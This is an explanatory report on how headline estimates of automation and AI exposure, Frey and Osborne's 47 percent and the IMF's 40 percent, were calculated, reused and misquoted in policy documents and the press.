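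In *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for works from 2015 to 2024 that matched the words "AI" and "policy", and counted how many cited at least one arXiv preprint. For American publications, the share rose from 3 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2023, then fell to 38 percent in 2024. For European publications, it rose from 5 percent to 41 percent, then fell to 38 percent, according to their table, although their discussion gives 48 percent for 2024. They state that they did not examine official policy documents, so their results are not evidence about governments. The percentages are also not comparable with Tran and colleagues' 41.9 percent, because an article with a single preprint among 80 references counts in full.

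Commenters and governments have no common way to mark which of their sources are unreviewed. Writers on Social Science Space (2023), a website for social scientists, suggested using one in policy documents.

### The press

News outlets around the world reported Georgieva's blog post within a day or so, and many officials presumably first saw the IMF's figure in the news. In *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking*, Dorta-González (2025) studied nearly 150,000 articles on policy subjects and found that those mentioned by news sites and blogs received more citations in policy documents, though citations from other academics mattered most. It is hard to say how much of this is the effect of the coverage, because a paper on a widely debated subject will attract both journalists and officials, even if neither group reads what the other writes.

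Citation counts also miss papers that reach policy documents through the press. Overton, which runs a large database of policy documents, notes that these documents quite often cite a news story or blog post about a piece of research rather than the research itself.

### Why officials use them

The most obvious reason policy documents use working papers is speed, since a ministry that has to publish an AI strategy this spring cannot wait for a journal. Institutions also put their working papers online for free, while many journal articles require a subscription. Tran and colleagues suggest that free access is one reason preprints are so common in public comments.

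International institutions also have data that a single government would struggle to collect. Lane could compare countries because the OECD had scored them all on the same 0-to-1 scale. Such data matter most to governments with few researchers of their own. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, analysed over 1.2 million government documents published between 2000 and 2024. Only 13 percent of the policy documents that African governments cited came from their own country, compared with 73 percent in Western Europe and similar countries, excluding the United States. A sizeable part of the foreign citations went to international organisations.

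Staff at these institutions also write for people who have to make decisions, while academic economists have more reason to explain what their papers add to earlier research. A finance ministry can therefore copy the advice in a Staff Discussion Note into a memo with few changes.

The institution's name may matter more than any of this. A civil servant who writes "the IMF estimates" in a briefing has a ready answer if the minister asks where the number comes from, whereas "two economists estimate" would lead the minister to ask who they are. It is hard to measure how often the name decides which source officials choose, but they often mistake IMF research for the Fund's own view, which suggests that the name matters a lot.

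### How often policy documents cite research

Overton launched its database in 2019, and much of the large-scale research on policy citations now depends on it. Overton defines policy documents broadly, as "documents written primarily for or by policymakers" and published by a policy-focused source. This includes documents from think tanks and intergovernmental organisations as well as governments.

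Murat, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy*, analysed the database as of June 2025, when it held about 17.5 million documents. They found that 7.7 percent of the documents cited scholarly research and 10.6 percent cited another policy document. The share citing scholarship depended heavily on the document's publisher.

| Publisher | Share of all documents (percent) | Documents citing scholarly research (percent) |
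|---|---|---|
| Governments | 85.7 | 4.7 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 8.0 | 20.9 |
| Think tanks | 6.0 | 31.0 |
| Others, mainly open repositories and NGOs | 0.3 | 68.3 |

Under Overton's definition, an IMF working paper can itself be a policy document. Economists routinely cite academic literature, so each such paper raises the 20.9 percent figure for intergovernmental organisations. Governments, meanwhile, publish many notices and routine documents that have no reason to cite anything. The gap in the table therefore doesn't show that intergovernmental organisations take research more than four times as seriously as governments do.

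The overall percentage also depends on which documents Overton collects. Fang, Dudek and colleagues (2024) found in *Science cited in policy documents* that about 14.5 percent of the 2.73 million documents in the database in June 2020 cited at least one scientific publication. Five years later the share was roughly half that. Overton had added many government documents in the meantime, which probably explains much of the fall, and officials may not have changed how often they cite research.

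Overton uses software to find references, and the software misses some. It looks up possible scholarly references in Crossref, a registry of academic publications, and leaves out doubtful matches to avoid including wrong ones. It works best with Western reference styles. English-language documents make up 67 percent of the collection but account for 83 percent of the scholarly references. The software can find references to other policy documents only if Overton already holds those documents. Overton also does not collect anything behind a login or a paywall, so its collection excludes confidential briefings.

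The delay in citations is another problem for a fast-moving subject like AI. Fang and colleagues checked how many of 18.3 million publications from 2010 to 2019 had received a policy citation by June 2020. About 6.5 percent of those from 2010 had at least one, compared with 0.8 percent of those from 2019. An AI paper from this year could therefore already be influential and hardly show up in the data. The field also matters, since 0.9 percent of computer science and mathematics papers were cited in policy documents, compared with 12.3 percent in the social sciences and humanities. This difference should favour papers about AI and jobs over papers about how the technology works.

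Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger's study comes closer to showing what governments themselves rely on, because it covers only government documents, and only those with references. Of these, 52 percent cited only policy sources, 24 percent cited only scholarly ones, and 24 percent cited both. Intergovernmental organisations had produced 11 percent (about 80,000) of the roughly 740,000 policy documents that governments cited. The study classified sources by who produced them, so an IMF working paper would normally belong in that group. The 11 percent figure is the best available estimate of institutions' share of the policy sources that governments cite, but it covers all subjects and combines working papers with flagship reports and formal recommendations.

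### Citation and influence

A citation does not show that the cited document changed a decision, or even that the person citing it had read it. Tran and colleagues report that Alexander Love studied 854 US federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love's explanation was that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend legally. Tran and colleagues also describe a study of congressional committees and think tanks in which only 5 percent of the cited papers were cited by both sides of the party divide. This is consistent with staff often looking for research that supports a position they already hold, although the two parties also work on different questions.

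An official can read an IMF note, change a plan because of it and never cite it. Overton calls policy citations "one narrow measure of evidence use", and its *Using policy related metrics responsibly in research assessment* advises people to concentrate on the qualitative side, such as finding good case studies.

Institutions still have good reasons to count policy citations. According to Overton, the IMF used Overton's data in a report to show the reach of papers from a joint research programme with Britain's former Department for International Development. A centre at the United Nations University searches the database for documents that cite its papers or mention its institutes by name. It also searches for documents that cite those documents, which it calls the "cascade" and which can include work by people who have never heard of the institution.

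The OECD's web page of citations shows how an institution can overstate its own influence. Five of its 15 entries are not outside citations, including an AI literacy framework that the OECD wrote with the European Commission, the OECD's own report on Korea, and a notice that the Council of Europe had received an invitation to an OECD meeting in 2020. The page also comments on many entries, and some of the comments go well beyond the evidence beside them. For the Congressional Research Service report, the evidence is a web address in footnote 6, but the comment describes that footnote as using the OECD's definition as "the primary international reference framework" for Congress's deliberations on AI regulation. The comment on the European Commission's science strategy refers to a "legislative footnote", but the strategy is a communication, which is not legislation. For the IMF paper on productivity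 in Europe, the quoted sentence credits a method from the IMF and data from the OECD, but the comment says the paper applied the OECD's own classification of industries.

A companion page for academic work has similar comments. One praises a book chapter for "the most comprehensive academic multi-tool citation" because the chapter includes three OECD web addresses.

The page of official citations is still useful because it names documents that anyone can check. Most of them use the OECD for definitions, principles or data, and only a few lead to a paper in its AI series. The 2023 entry is the most convincing. When EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act that December, the Council of the EU announced that the deal aligned the law's definition of an AI system with the OECD's approach. The OECD calls this the most consequential citation on the page, and here the claim is fair, because the OECD's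 work affected the wording of a law. But the definition came from the Recommendation on AI, not from a working paper.

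## How did "47 percent of jobs" become conventional wisdom?

Two Oxford researchers published the best-known estimate of how many jobs machines could take over in a working paper in September 2013. The estimate did not have government backing, unlike the OECD's definition of an AI system, which entered EU law through a Recommendation that governments had adopted. By the end of 2016, the World Bank, the ILO, the Bank of England's chief economist and President Obama's economic advisers had all used the paper's results to produce their own estimates.

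### From 70 occupations to 47 percent

Frey and Osborne (2013), in *The Future of Employment*, asked how many existing American jobs computers and robots might become able to do. Frey is an economist, and Osborne works on machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Labour economists had mostly assumed that computers replace routine work, such as bookkeeping, because someone can write down the rules for it. In 2004 two of them, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, gave a left turn against oncoming traffic as an example of something too complicated to reduce to rules. By October 2010 Google had self-driving Toyota Priuses. Frey and Osborne concluded that computers were no longer limited to routine work, and that only three kinds of task, which they called bottlenecks, would delay automation for long: handling irregular objects in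 untidy surroundings, creative work, and work that depends on social intelligence.

Frey and Osborne started by labelling 70 occupations, choosing only those they felt most confident about. Working with a group of machine-learning researchers, and drawing on a workshop at Oxford's engineering department, they read each occupation's job description and task list in O\*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. They asked whether state-of-the-art equipment could do the job, assuming that enough data was available. An occupation got a 1 if they thought machines could do all of its tasks, and a 0 otherwise. Cashiers, taxi drivers and loan officers got a 1, while surgeons, clergy and chief executives got a 0. Of the 70 occupations, 37 got a 1.

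O\*NET also rates occupations on standard scales, and Frey and Osborne picked nine of these to represent the bottlenecks. Three represented handling objects (finger dexterity, manual dexterity and work in cramped spaces), two represented creativity (originality and knowledge of fine arts), and four represented social intelligence (social perceptiveness, negotiation, persuasion, and assisting and caring for others).

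They then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. The classifier calculates a number, f, from an occupation's nine ratings and converts it into a probability with the formula P = 1 / (1 + e^−f). An f of zero gives a probability of 0.5, and a large positive f gives one close to 1. An occupation whose ratings resemble those of the jobs labelled 1 gets a high probability. One that resembles none of the 70 labelled jobs gets a probability near 0.5, the default Frey and Osborne set for such cases.

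Frey and Osborne tested the classifier by training it on half of the 70 occupations and having it predict the labels of the other half, repeating this 100 times with different halves. It scored 0.894 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. This means that, given one occupation with each label, it would rank them in the order the labels implied about nine times in ten. The score measured only agreement with the labels, which nobody could check because people were still doing the jobs. If the group had misjudged some type of work, the classifier would have learned the mistake and applied it to similar occupations.

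Finally, Frey and Osborne trained the classifier on all 70 occupations and used it to score 702 occupations, which covered 97 percent of US employment. They called a score of 0.7 or more high risk and a score below 0.3 low risk, and added up how many people worked in each group in 2010. High-risk occupations had 47 percent of the jobs, or about 65 million. Another 19 percent were at medium risk and 33 percent at low risk.

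### What Frey and Osborne claimed

In their section on limitations, they write, "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated." They estimated what machines could technically do "over some unspecified number of years". They left out wages, the price of equipment, regulation and public resistance, all of which affect whether an employer buys the machine. They also left out the jobs that new technology creates and the common case where a machine takes over part of a job and the worker spends more time on the rest.

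Other passages make the number look more like a forecast. Frey and Osborne wrote that readers could treat the probabilities as "a rough timeline", with high-scoring occupations likely to be automated "relatively soon", and they defined jobs at risk as those they expected could be automated "perhaps over the next decade or two". A journalist who wrote that robots would take nearly half of all jobs within 20 years was ignoring the caveat, but could have cited these sentences.

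### How institutions reused the scores

Applying the scores to another country requires only the number of people in each occupation there. Consultants and academics soon did this for Germany, Japan, Singapore, South Africa, Australia and other countries. In 2015 the BBC put the scores into an online tool called "Will a robot take your job?", which drew 1.3 million page views on its first day.

In November 2015 Andy Haldane, then the Bank of England's chief economist, estimated in a speech to Britain's Trades Union Congress that automation could put up to 15 million jobs at risk in the UK and 80 million in the United States (Haldane 2015, *Labour's share*). The American figure is more than half of all US jobs, compared with the 47 percent that Frey and Osborne had found. It is higher mainly because Haldane multiplied each occupation's probability of automation by the number of people in it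 and summed the results, while Frey and Osborne counted only jobs in occupations with a probability above 0.7.

Suppose a country has three occupations with 100 workers each, and their scores are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1. Frey and Osborne would count only the first occupation, or 100 jobs out of 300, which is 33 percent. Haldane would add 90, 60 and 10 to get 160 jobs, or 53 percent. Both sums are valid, but the first counts all the jobs in high-risk occupations, while the second weights the jobs in every occupation by their risk. A reader who saw only the results would think the risk had gone up.

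Haldane told the unions that such projections "may be far too pessimistic", and the printed speech had a notice that the views were not necessarily the Bank's. The Bank of England's *Labour's Share* (2015), a news release about the speech, quoted the line that technology "has enriched labour, not immiserated it". Even so, Chu's *Independent* report, *Robots put 15 million UK jobs at risk, warns Bank of England* (2015), attributed the figure to "calculations by the Bank of England". Haldane had applied the Oxford scores to British employment data without testing them.

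The World Bank's flagship *World Development Report 2016* estimated that two-thirds of jobs in developing countries could be susceptible to automation "from a pure technological standpoint". The report's team weighted Frey and Osborne's score for each American occupation by employment in each country. This sounds more like Haldane's sum than a count of jobs above 0.7. It would explain why the team, citing Frey and Osborne among others, put estimates for the United States and Europe between 50 and 60 percent.

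Using American scores abroad assumes that a tailor in Ethiopia does the same tasks as a tailor in Ohio. In *Global Automation Atlas*, Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026) argue that such fixed scores limit comparison across countries. They classified tasks separately for each of 124 countries and distinguished automation that replaces workers from automation that helps them.

The World Bank's team copied the scores but also calculated a second set of estimates that allowed for how slowly earlier technologies had reached poorer countries, and plotted both sets on the same chart. The chart's title states that lower wages and slower adoption moderate the effects. In the text, the team wrote that large-scale net job losses "should not be a concern for most developing countries in the short term". These additions were sensible, but the adjustment concerned when automation would arrive, and the team had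 no way to check whether the scores themselves were right.

The ILO's study, a 2016 working paper by Jae-Hee Chang and Phu Huynh, also applied the Oxford approach to new data, and estimated that about 56 percent of jobs in five South-East Asian countries were at high risk of automation. The World Trade Organization (WTO) and the IMF used the Oxford paper too, according to *Informing policy by raising awareness of the societal and economic effects*, the University of Oxford's statement about the paper's influence. The WTO used the 47 percent figure in its 2017 flagship report to illustrate the outlook for the United States, and noted that consultancies and academics had "replicated" the method for European countries, Australia, Canada, Japan and New Zealand. In 2018, IMF staff combined the result with other research to build scenarios of how easily machines could substitute for workers.

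It is misleading to say that the Oxford estimate was replicated in other countries. In science, replicating a finding usually means repeating the study independently to see whether the result holds. The researchers who extended the estimate mostly reused its occupation scores, which were based on the same 70 labels. By 2018 officials could find similar, alarming percentages for dozens of countries and might reasonably have taken them as confirmation, but these percentages came from the same group's judgement applied repeatedly.

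Governments used the scores in much the same way. President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers matched them to hourly wages and presented the result as evidence for a strong training and education agenda. In Britain, the Taylor Review of working practices, commissioned by the prime minister, cited the paper in its section on automation. These uses depend less on the 47 percent than on the ranking of occupations. Even if all the scores are too high, the advice to train people for jobs that need social or creative skills still follows, provided the order is about right.

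### How the World Bank's president quoted the figures

In October 2016, during the week of the World Bank's annual meetings, the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, said that "research based on World Bank data" had predicted that automation threatened 85 percent of Ethiopia's jobs, 77 percent of China's and 69 percent of India's (Kim 2016, *Speech by World Bank President Jim Yong Kim*). These estimates do not allow for slow adoption, and Kim did not mention the lower ones that do. He did add "If this is true", before arguing that countries should rethink their infrastructure and invest more in education and in children's early years, and the higher numbers strengthened his case.

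Two days later Rediff (2016), an Indian news site, reported the figures as "World Bank research". The World Bank's blog repeated them, with the softer wording that automation "could threaten up to" these shares.

The "if" was gone by the following April, when Kim (2017), in *Opening Remarks by World Bank Group President Jim Yong Kim*, told reporters: "We estimate that two-thirds of all jobs" in developing countries "will be wiped out by automation." The estimate came from a report that the Bank had issued in its own name, but Kim misrepresented it. The report said that jobs *could be susceptible* on purely technical grounds, and that mass job loss was not a short-term worry. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that Kim said it was unclear how fast this would happen, so he was hedging about the date but no longer about the outcome. Business Insider's *The head of the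 World Bank is pushing a terrifying prediction* covered another speech in May, in which Kim repeated the figures for Ethiopia and China and added 72 percent for Thailand.

The report already contained the caveats, so better review would not have prevented any of this. *The Rise of the Robot Reserve Army* (2018), a working paper from the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, is more careful with a similar figure. Its abstract puts the number of jobs in developing countries that are susceptible to automation at 1.8 billion, or two-thirds of the labour force, "from today's technological standpoint".

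Figures counted in different ways also ended up side by side. Frey and Osborne extended their work to other countries with Craig Holmes, a colleague, in a report with Citi, the bank that supported their research programme. Frey (2019), in *Technology at Work v4.0*, credited the 57 percent average for OECD countries and the figures for India and China to the Oxford group "together with the World Bank". G20 Insights' *The Future of Jobs and Growth* (2022), a policy brief for the G20 group of large economies, gives the American 47 percent, the OECD's 57 and China's 77 in a single sentence. Some of the gap between the American and Chinese figures may come from counting jobs above a cut-off in one country and averaging scores in the other, but a reader would naturally conclude that Chinese jobs are far more exposed.

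### The OECD working papers: 9 and 14 percent

The most influential correction was also a working paper, *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, which Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn published in the OECD's series on employment in 2016. They estimated that 9 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation, both on average across 21 countries and in the United States.

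Arntz and her co-authors objected that machines take over tasks, while Frey and Osborne had scored whole occupations. If bookkeepers get a score of 0.98, every bookkeeper in the country counts as at risk. But one bookkeeper may spend all day entering figures, and another may spend half of it explaining accounts to clients, which is much harder to automate. Arntz and her co-authors therefore used an OECD survey of adult skills, in which workers report what they do in their jobs. They estimated how American workers' reported tasks relate to Frey and Osborne's scores for their occupations, used that relationship to calculate a probability for each worker, and counted those above 0.7. Most workers did at least some tasks that are hard to automate, so their probabilities moved away from the extremes and few stayed above 0.7.

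A second OECD working paper, by Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini, followed in 2018 and covered 32 countries. Nedelkoska and Quintini went back to the 70 labelled occupations and related them to the tasks that individual Canadian workers reported in the same survey. They gave 14 percent of jobs a probability of automation above 0.7. Another 32 percent fell between 0.5 and 0.7, where they expected the job to change a great deal but not necessarily disappear. Lowering the cut-off from 0.7 to 0.5 therefore gives 46 percent, so the paper could still be used to support the claim of "nearly half of jobs".

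| Estimate | What got a score | How jobs were counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne, 2013, United States | Occupations | All jobs in occupations at 0.7 or above | 47 percent |
| Haldane, 2015, United Kingdom | Occupations | Number of workers times score | Up to 15 million jobs |
| World Bank, 2016, developing countries | Occupations, with American scores | Scores weighted by employment | Two-thirds |
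| Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn, 2016, 21 OECD countries | Individual workers | Workers above 0.7 | 9 percent |
| Nedelkoska and Quintini, 2018, 32 countries | Individual workers | Workers above 0.7 | 14 percent |

Some of the drop from 47 percent to 9 percent is a result of coarse data, so the lower figure is not necessarily the correct one. In *Behind the headline number* (2019), the University of Melbourne economists Coelli and Borland were highly critical of Frey and Osborne, but they thought most of the drop had little to do with differences between workers in the same occupation. The survey data sort workers into only 39 broad occupation groups and ask about a limited set of tasks. If a group contains one occupation with a score of 0.95 and another with 0.05, and their members answer the survey in similar ways, the model will give them all a score near 0.5, and none will count as high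 risk.

The OECD estimates also depend on the Oxford labels. Arntz and her co-authors used Frey and Osborne's scores as their dependent variable, and Nedelkoska and Quintini used the original 70 labels. The two papers show that the unit of analysis can change the result fivefold, but neither tested whether the workshop had been right about what machines could do.

The correction came quickly, three years after the original paper and before the original was in a journal. People still quoted 47 percent, and Kim's speeches came after the correction. Britain's funding bodies judge universities partly on the influence of their research outside academia, and the University of Oxford wrote a statement about the original paper for that exercise. The statement presents the 2016 paper as evidence that an institution had taken up the research, saying that "The OECD concluded that low-qualified workers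 bore the brunt" of adjustment to automation. Its list of evidence identifies the document as a working paper, so the university knew what it was citing. But attributing the conclusion to the OECD makes it better evidence of influence than attributing it to three economists writing in an OECD working paper.

### Coelli and Borland's test

Coelli and Borland first examined the labels. The Oxford group had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although O\*NET lists interviewing workers, advising management and designing accounting systems among their tasks. The question used for labeling also assumed that "big data" would be available, which left out the work of finding information, a part of many jobs. Coelli and Borland found no explanation of how the experts' opinions were combined into a single label. They also suspected that experts in a technology tend to overestimate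 its effects.

Coelli and Borland also found a problem with the supposed bottlenecks to automation. If dexterity is one of them, jobs that need more of it should get lower risk scores, but across the 702 occupations they tended to get higher ones. Frey and Osborne had noticed that dexterity was greater in their medium- and high-risk groups than in the low-risk one, and took this to mean that the medium-risk jobs would not be automated until robots improved. Coelli and Borland saw it as evidence that the labels contradicted the theory.

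The estimate also depended heavily on the cut-off. Counting occupations that scored above 0.5 puts 64 percent of US jobs at high risk, while counting only those above 0.9 puts 31 percent there. Because the scores bunched at the two ends, Frey and Osborne predicted two waves of automation with a plateau in between. Coelli and Borland thought the bunching was much more likely to come from the type of model, combined with labels that split almost evenly between 1 and 0.

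Then they compared the scores with what happened to employment in 701 US occupations between 2013 and 2018. They asked only whether the scores helped explain which occupations grew faster, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast employment. Jobs in the high-risk occupations grew by about 7.4 percent over the five years, against about 10.9 percent in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant. When they used the full range of probabilities instead of the 0.7 cut-off, occupations with higher scores did grow more slowly, and the link was statistically significant.

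That link mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland accounted for an older classification, which sorts jobs by whether they are routine and whether they are manual. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 percent, while the other three categories grew by 11 or 12 percent. Within each category, an occupation's Oxford score added almost no information. Frey and Osborne had justified their method by arguing that the older approach could not deal with new technology. Employment of personal care aides, one of their high-risk occupations, grew from 1.14 million to over 2 million.

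The test covered only five years of a claim about the next decade or two, and employers had hardly begun to use the kind of machine learning that Frey and Osborne had in mind. It is therefore weak evidence about the long run. It is stronger evidence about how useful the scores were to governments, which were using them at the time to decide which workers needed help soon. The older classification would have worked at least as well for that purpose. Coelli and Borland's study is itself a working paper, with a notice that it has not been peer-reviewed.

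The University of Oxford's statement, which covers the period to July 2020, defends the method but does not respond to Coelli and Borland. According to the statement, the classifier treated the experts' labels as uncertain and could overrule them. For example, the experts had labelled waiters and waitresses as not automatable, but the classifier rated these jobs as automatable, and some American restaurants later introduced tablets for ordering. The statement also cites the classifier's success in predicting labels that were not used to train it as proof that the results are "at least self-consistent". The check did establish that, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the labels were wrong.

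### What the journal added

*The future of employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2016) is the refereed version. *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* received the manuscript on 24 September 2015, accepted it 11 months later, in August 2016, and published it online that September and in print in 2017. The longer delay was the two years before Frey and Osborne submitted it, and by then the BBC had already built its tool.

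By Oxford's account, the journal version had "only minor changes". It kept the 47 percent figure and the caveat that the authors made no attempt to estimate actual job losses. Coelli and Borland's quotations from the 2017 text show that it also kept the comparison with a rough timeline. The referees' reports are not public, so nobody outside the journal knows what they asked for. A demanding referee could have asked how the experts settled disagreements, told the authors to choose between a timeline and no forecast, or requested the result at several cut-offs, which Coelli and Borland later worked out from the published table of scores.

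Journal publication mostly added status to the 47 percent estimate, which officials who preferred refereed sources could now cite. They could also cite 9 percent, since Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn published a version of their work in another journal, *Economics Letters*, in 2017. Both estimates had passed peer review and covered the same country, but one was about five times the other, so a minister deciding which to believe would have had to look at the methods.

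### How the estimate looks now

In a 2018 post on the Oxford Martin School's website, Frey and Osborne wrote that people had often taken their estimates to imply an employment apocalypse, which they had never meant to suggest. Their point was that the potential scope of automation was vast. When the first of their "decade or two" ended in 2023, American employers had many more people on their payrolls than in 2010. The 47 percent was a poor guide to the job losses that people took it to predict, though this does not refute the paper, which was not about total employment.

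The ranking of occupations has held up less well than the headline figure. In their introduction, Frey and Osborne expected legal writing and truck driving to be automated soon, but not persuasion. Language models can now draft legal documents, but people still drive nearly all trucks. In an experiment published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had volunteers debate online against either a person or the language model GPT-4. GPT-4 was more persuasive than the human debaters when it had basic personal information about its opponents.

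Frey and Osborne also expected automation to fall mainly on low-paid workers with little education. They rated most jobs in computing, science, law and the media as low risk because these jobs require originality or social skill. Since then, AI has advanced especially fast in software, writing and mathematics. Measures that economists designed for current AI, such as the IMF's exposure measure, tend to rank office and professional work among the most exposed.

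In *Generative AI and the Future of Work*, first released in 2023, the two authors reconsidered their argument. They concluded that the potential scope of automation had widened since 2013 because AI could now do some creative work and handle some online social interaction. They still expected work that depends on meeting people in person to be hard to replace.

Researchers at the workshop gave their opinion of what the machines of 2013 could do in about 70 occupations, and a classifier extended those judgments to the rest. A policy document that cites 47 percent as an estimate of what AI can do today is therefore using an estimate based on 2013 technology.

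## What does "40 percent of jobs are exposed to AI" measure, and how has it been repeated?

Officials who want a newer number than Frey and Osborne's 47 percent have often used one from the IMF. *Gen-AI* (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues, 2024), a Staff Discussion Note, estimated that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide are exposed to AI. Exposure here means the overlap between what AI can do and the abilities an occupation requires, so a job can be highly exposed because AI will help the person who does it. The note did not estimate how many jobs machines could take over, whereas Frey and Osborne did.

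The 40 percent figure appears in the note's executive summary but not in its abstract. Georgieva's blog post, published the same day as the note, made it famous.

### How the authors measured exposure

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans published the exposure index in 2021. They took ten applications of AI, such as image recognition, translation and language modelling, and 52 human abilities from O\*NET, the database Frey and Osborne had used. They asked paid online workers how closely each application related to each ability, and added up the answers to get a score for each ability. An occupation's exposure is the average of those scores, weighted by how important each ability is in the job and how much of it the job demands.

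Suppose written comprehension scores 0.9 and stamina scores 0.1. If a clerk's job depends on them in a ratio of eight to two, its exposure is (0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 2) / 10, or 0.74. A warehouse loader's job with the opposite ratio gets 0.26. These scores mean only that the clerk's job overlaps with AI more than the loader's does, not that AI can do 74 percent of a clerk's work. The IMF note's title refers to generative AI, but Felten and his co-authors built this index before ChatGPT existed.

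Earlier users of such indices often treated exposure as if it meant replacement. Cazzaniga and colleagues tried to separate the two with an index of complementarity from a 2023 IMF working paper, which five of the note's eight authors had written. The index uses O\*NET's descriptions of people's work settings and the skills they need. For example, if a mistake would have serious consequences, society is more likely to insist that a person makes the final decision. The five decided case by case which features of a job would have this effect.

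Judges and clerical workers are both highly exposed to AI because it is good at analysing text. Few societies would let software give verdicts without supervision, so AI will probably make judges more productive. Clerical workers have much less of this protection, so AI is more likely to replace them.

The two indices can be combined in a single score:

adjusted exposure = exposure × (1 − (θ − θ_min))

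Here θ is the occupation's complementarity and θ_min is the lowest complementarity of any occupation. If θ_min is 0.4, a lawyer with an exposure of 0.8 and a θ of 0.7 gets an adjusted score of 0.56. The adjustment substantially lowers the scores of professionals and managers and leaves clerical workers with the highest average score.

The headline shares use a simpler method than this adjusted score. It sorts occupations into three groups: high exposure with high complementarity, high exposure with low complementarity, and low exposure. "High" means above the median across all occupations.

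### A worked example with ten occupations

The scores and numbers of workers in this table are invented.

| Occupation | Exposure | Complementarity | Workers per 100, rich country | Workers per 100, poor country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telemarketer | 0.95 | Low | 8 | 1 |
| Accounts clerk | 0.90 | Low | 25 | 9 |
| Lawyer | 0.80 | High | 4 | 1 |
| Teacher | 0.75 | High | 11 | 6 |
| Manager | 0.70 | High | 12 | 3 |
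| Shop assistant | 0.50 | Not used | 14 | 12 |
| Driver | 0.40 | Not used | 8 | 8 |
| Cook | 0.30 | Not used | 7 | 5 |
| Builder | 0.20 | Not used | 8 | 10 |
| Farm worker | 0.10 | Not used | 3 | 45 |

The median score is 0.60, halfway between the manager's and the shop assistant's, so the top five occupations count as highly exposed. They employ 60 of every 100 workers in the rich country and 20 of every 100 in the poor one. Each occupation has the same score in both countries, so the difference comes entirely from how many people work in offices and how many on farms.

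The data do not require the cut-off to be at the median. The rich country's share would be 37 percent if only the top three occupations counted as highly exposed, and 82 percent if the top seven did.

Suppose AI improves and every score doubles. The median doubles too, the same five occupations remain above it, and the shares stay at 60 and 20 percent. General progress in AI, however large, therefore cannot raise the share. The share can change if people move to different jobs or if the order of the occupations changes, but it may not move in the expected direction. If self-driving improved and the driver's score rose from 0.40 to 0.72, drivers would overtake managers, who would then fall below the median. The rich country's share would drop from 60 to 56 percent even though AI could do more of its work.

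Taken literally, the IMF's claim is that about 40 percent of the world's workers are in the half of occupations whose required abilities overlap most with AI's. This is much more informative about the world's mix of jobs than about AI.

### The results and the authors' warnings

Cazzaniga and colleagues applied the three groups to employment data from the ILO. Their averages give more weight to countries with more people of working age.

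| Country group | High exposure, high complementarity (percent) | High exposure, low complementarity (percent) | Total highly exposed (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced economies | 27 | 33 | 60 |
| Emerging market economies | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| Low-income countries | 8 | 18 | 26 |

In six countries with detailed surveys, the highly exposed share ranged from 26 percent in India to almost 70 percent in the UK, with Brazil at 41 percent and the United States at about 60 percent. Women were more exposed than men in most of the six. People with more education were more exposed in all of them, but they were also much more likely to be in jobs that AI would complement.

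The most important limit stated in "Gen-AI: Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work" is that both of its indices offer "only a relative interpretation", showing whether an occupation is more or less exposed than others. The paper also assumes that an occupation involves the same tasks everywhere, and that neither those tasks nor the size of each industry changes, so it describes its results as more relevant to the short and medium term. Its categories don't account for how quickly firms adopt AI, what adoption costs them, or any extra demand for workers if AI makes the economy richer. Workers in occupations with high complementarity may still lose their jobs if they can't use the new tools.

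Despite these warnings, Cazzaniga and colleagues describe low-exposure occupations, including dishwashers and performers, as having "minimal or no potential for AI application". An index that only ranks occupations cannot show this. The shop assistant in the example above is in the low group only because five other jobs scored higher.

The note also contains small inconsistencies that a referee might have caught, though they do not seem to affect the headline figure. It gives its coverage as 142 countries, but its appendix lists 125 for the chart with the headline shares. The number 142 matches a different chart, on employment in information technology. The note also refers to 72 occupation groups at a level where the ILO's classification has 43.

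### From "exposed" to "eliminated"

The wording first became looser inside the note. The main text puts about 40 percent of workers in "high-exposure occupations", but the executive summary says "almost 40 percent of global employment is exposed to AI". Without the word "high", readers are likely to conclude that the other 60 percent of jobs are not exposed at all.

Georgieva's blog post of 14 January 2024 went further. In the copy published by ISSA, an international association of social security agencies, as *AI Will Transform the Global Economy. Let's Make Sure It Benefits Humanity* (2024), the line under the title states that AI "will affect almost 40 percent of jobs", while the text below it kept "exposed". "Will affect" is a forecast, which IMF staff had not made. Georgieva did credit them with the analysis, and another copy, Global Issues' *AI Will Transform the Global Economy* (2024),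 includes her warning that the net effect is "difficult to foresee".

Journalists mostly used the line under the title. Nation Thailand's *IMF chief says AI will affect almost 40% of jobs worldwide* (2024) is typical. Georgieva told the news agency AFP that 60 percent of jobs in advanced economies would be "impacted", in an interview that Daily Guardian carried in the Philippines as *AI to impact 60 pct of advanced economy jobs*. The article also stated that half of these jobs "will be negatively affected", although the original wording was "may be". Florence Jaumotte, a co-author of the paper, was more careful. Her slides for a talk in March 2024, *Gen-AI* (Jaumotte 2024), repeated the disclaimer that the views were not necessarily the IMF's.

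Two years later the number was the same, but descriptions of it varied between events. Digital Watch's *IMF chief sounds alarm at Davos 2026 over AI* (2026) reported that AI "could affect" 40 percent of jobs worldwide and attributed this to "IMF research". According to Rediff (2026), Georgieva said in February that 40 percent of jobs "will be affected by AI, some enhanced, others eliminated".

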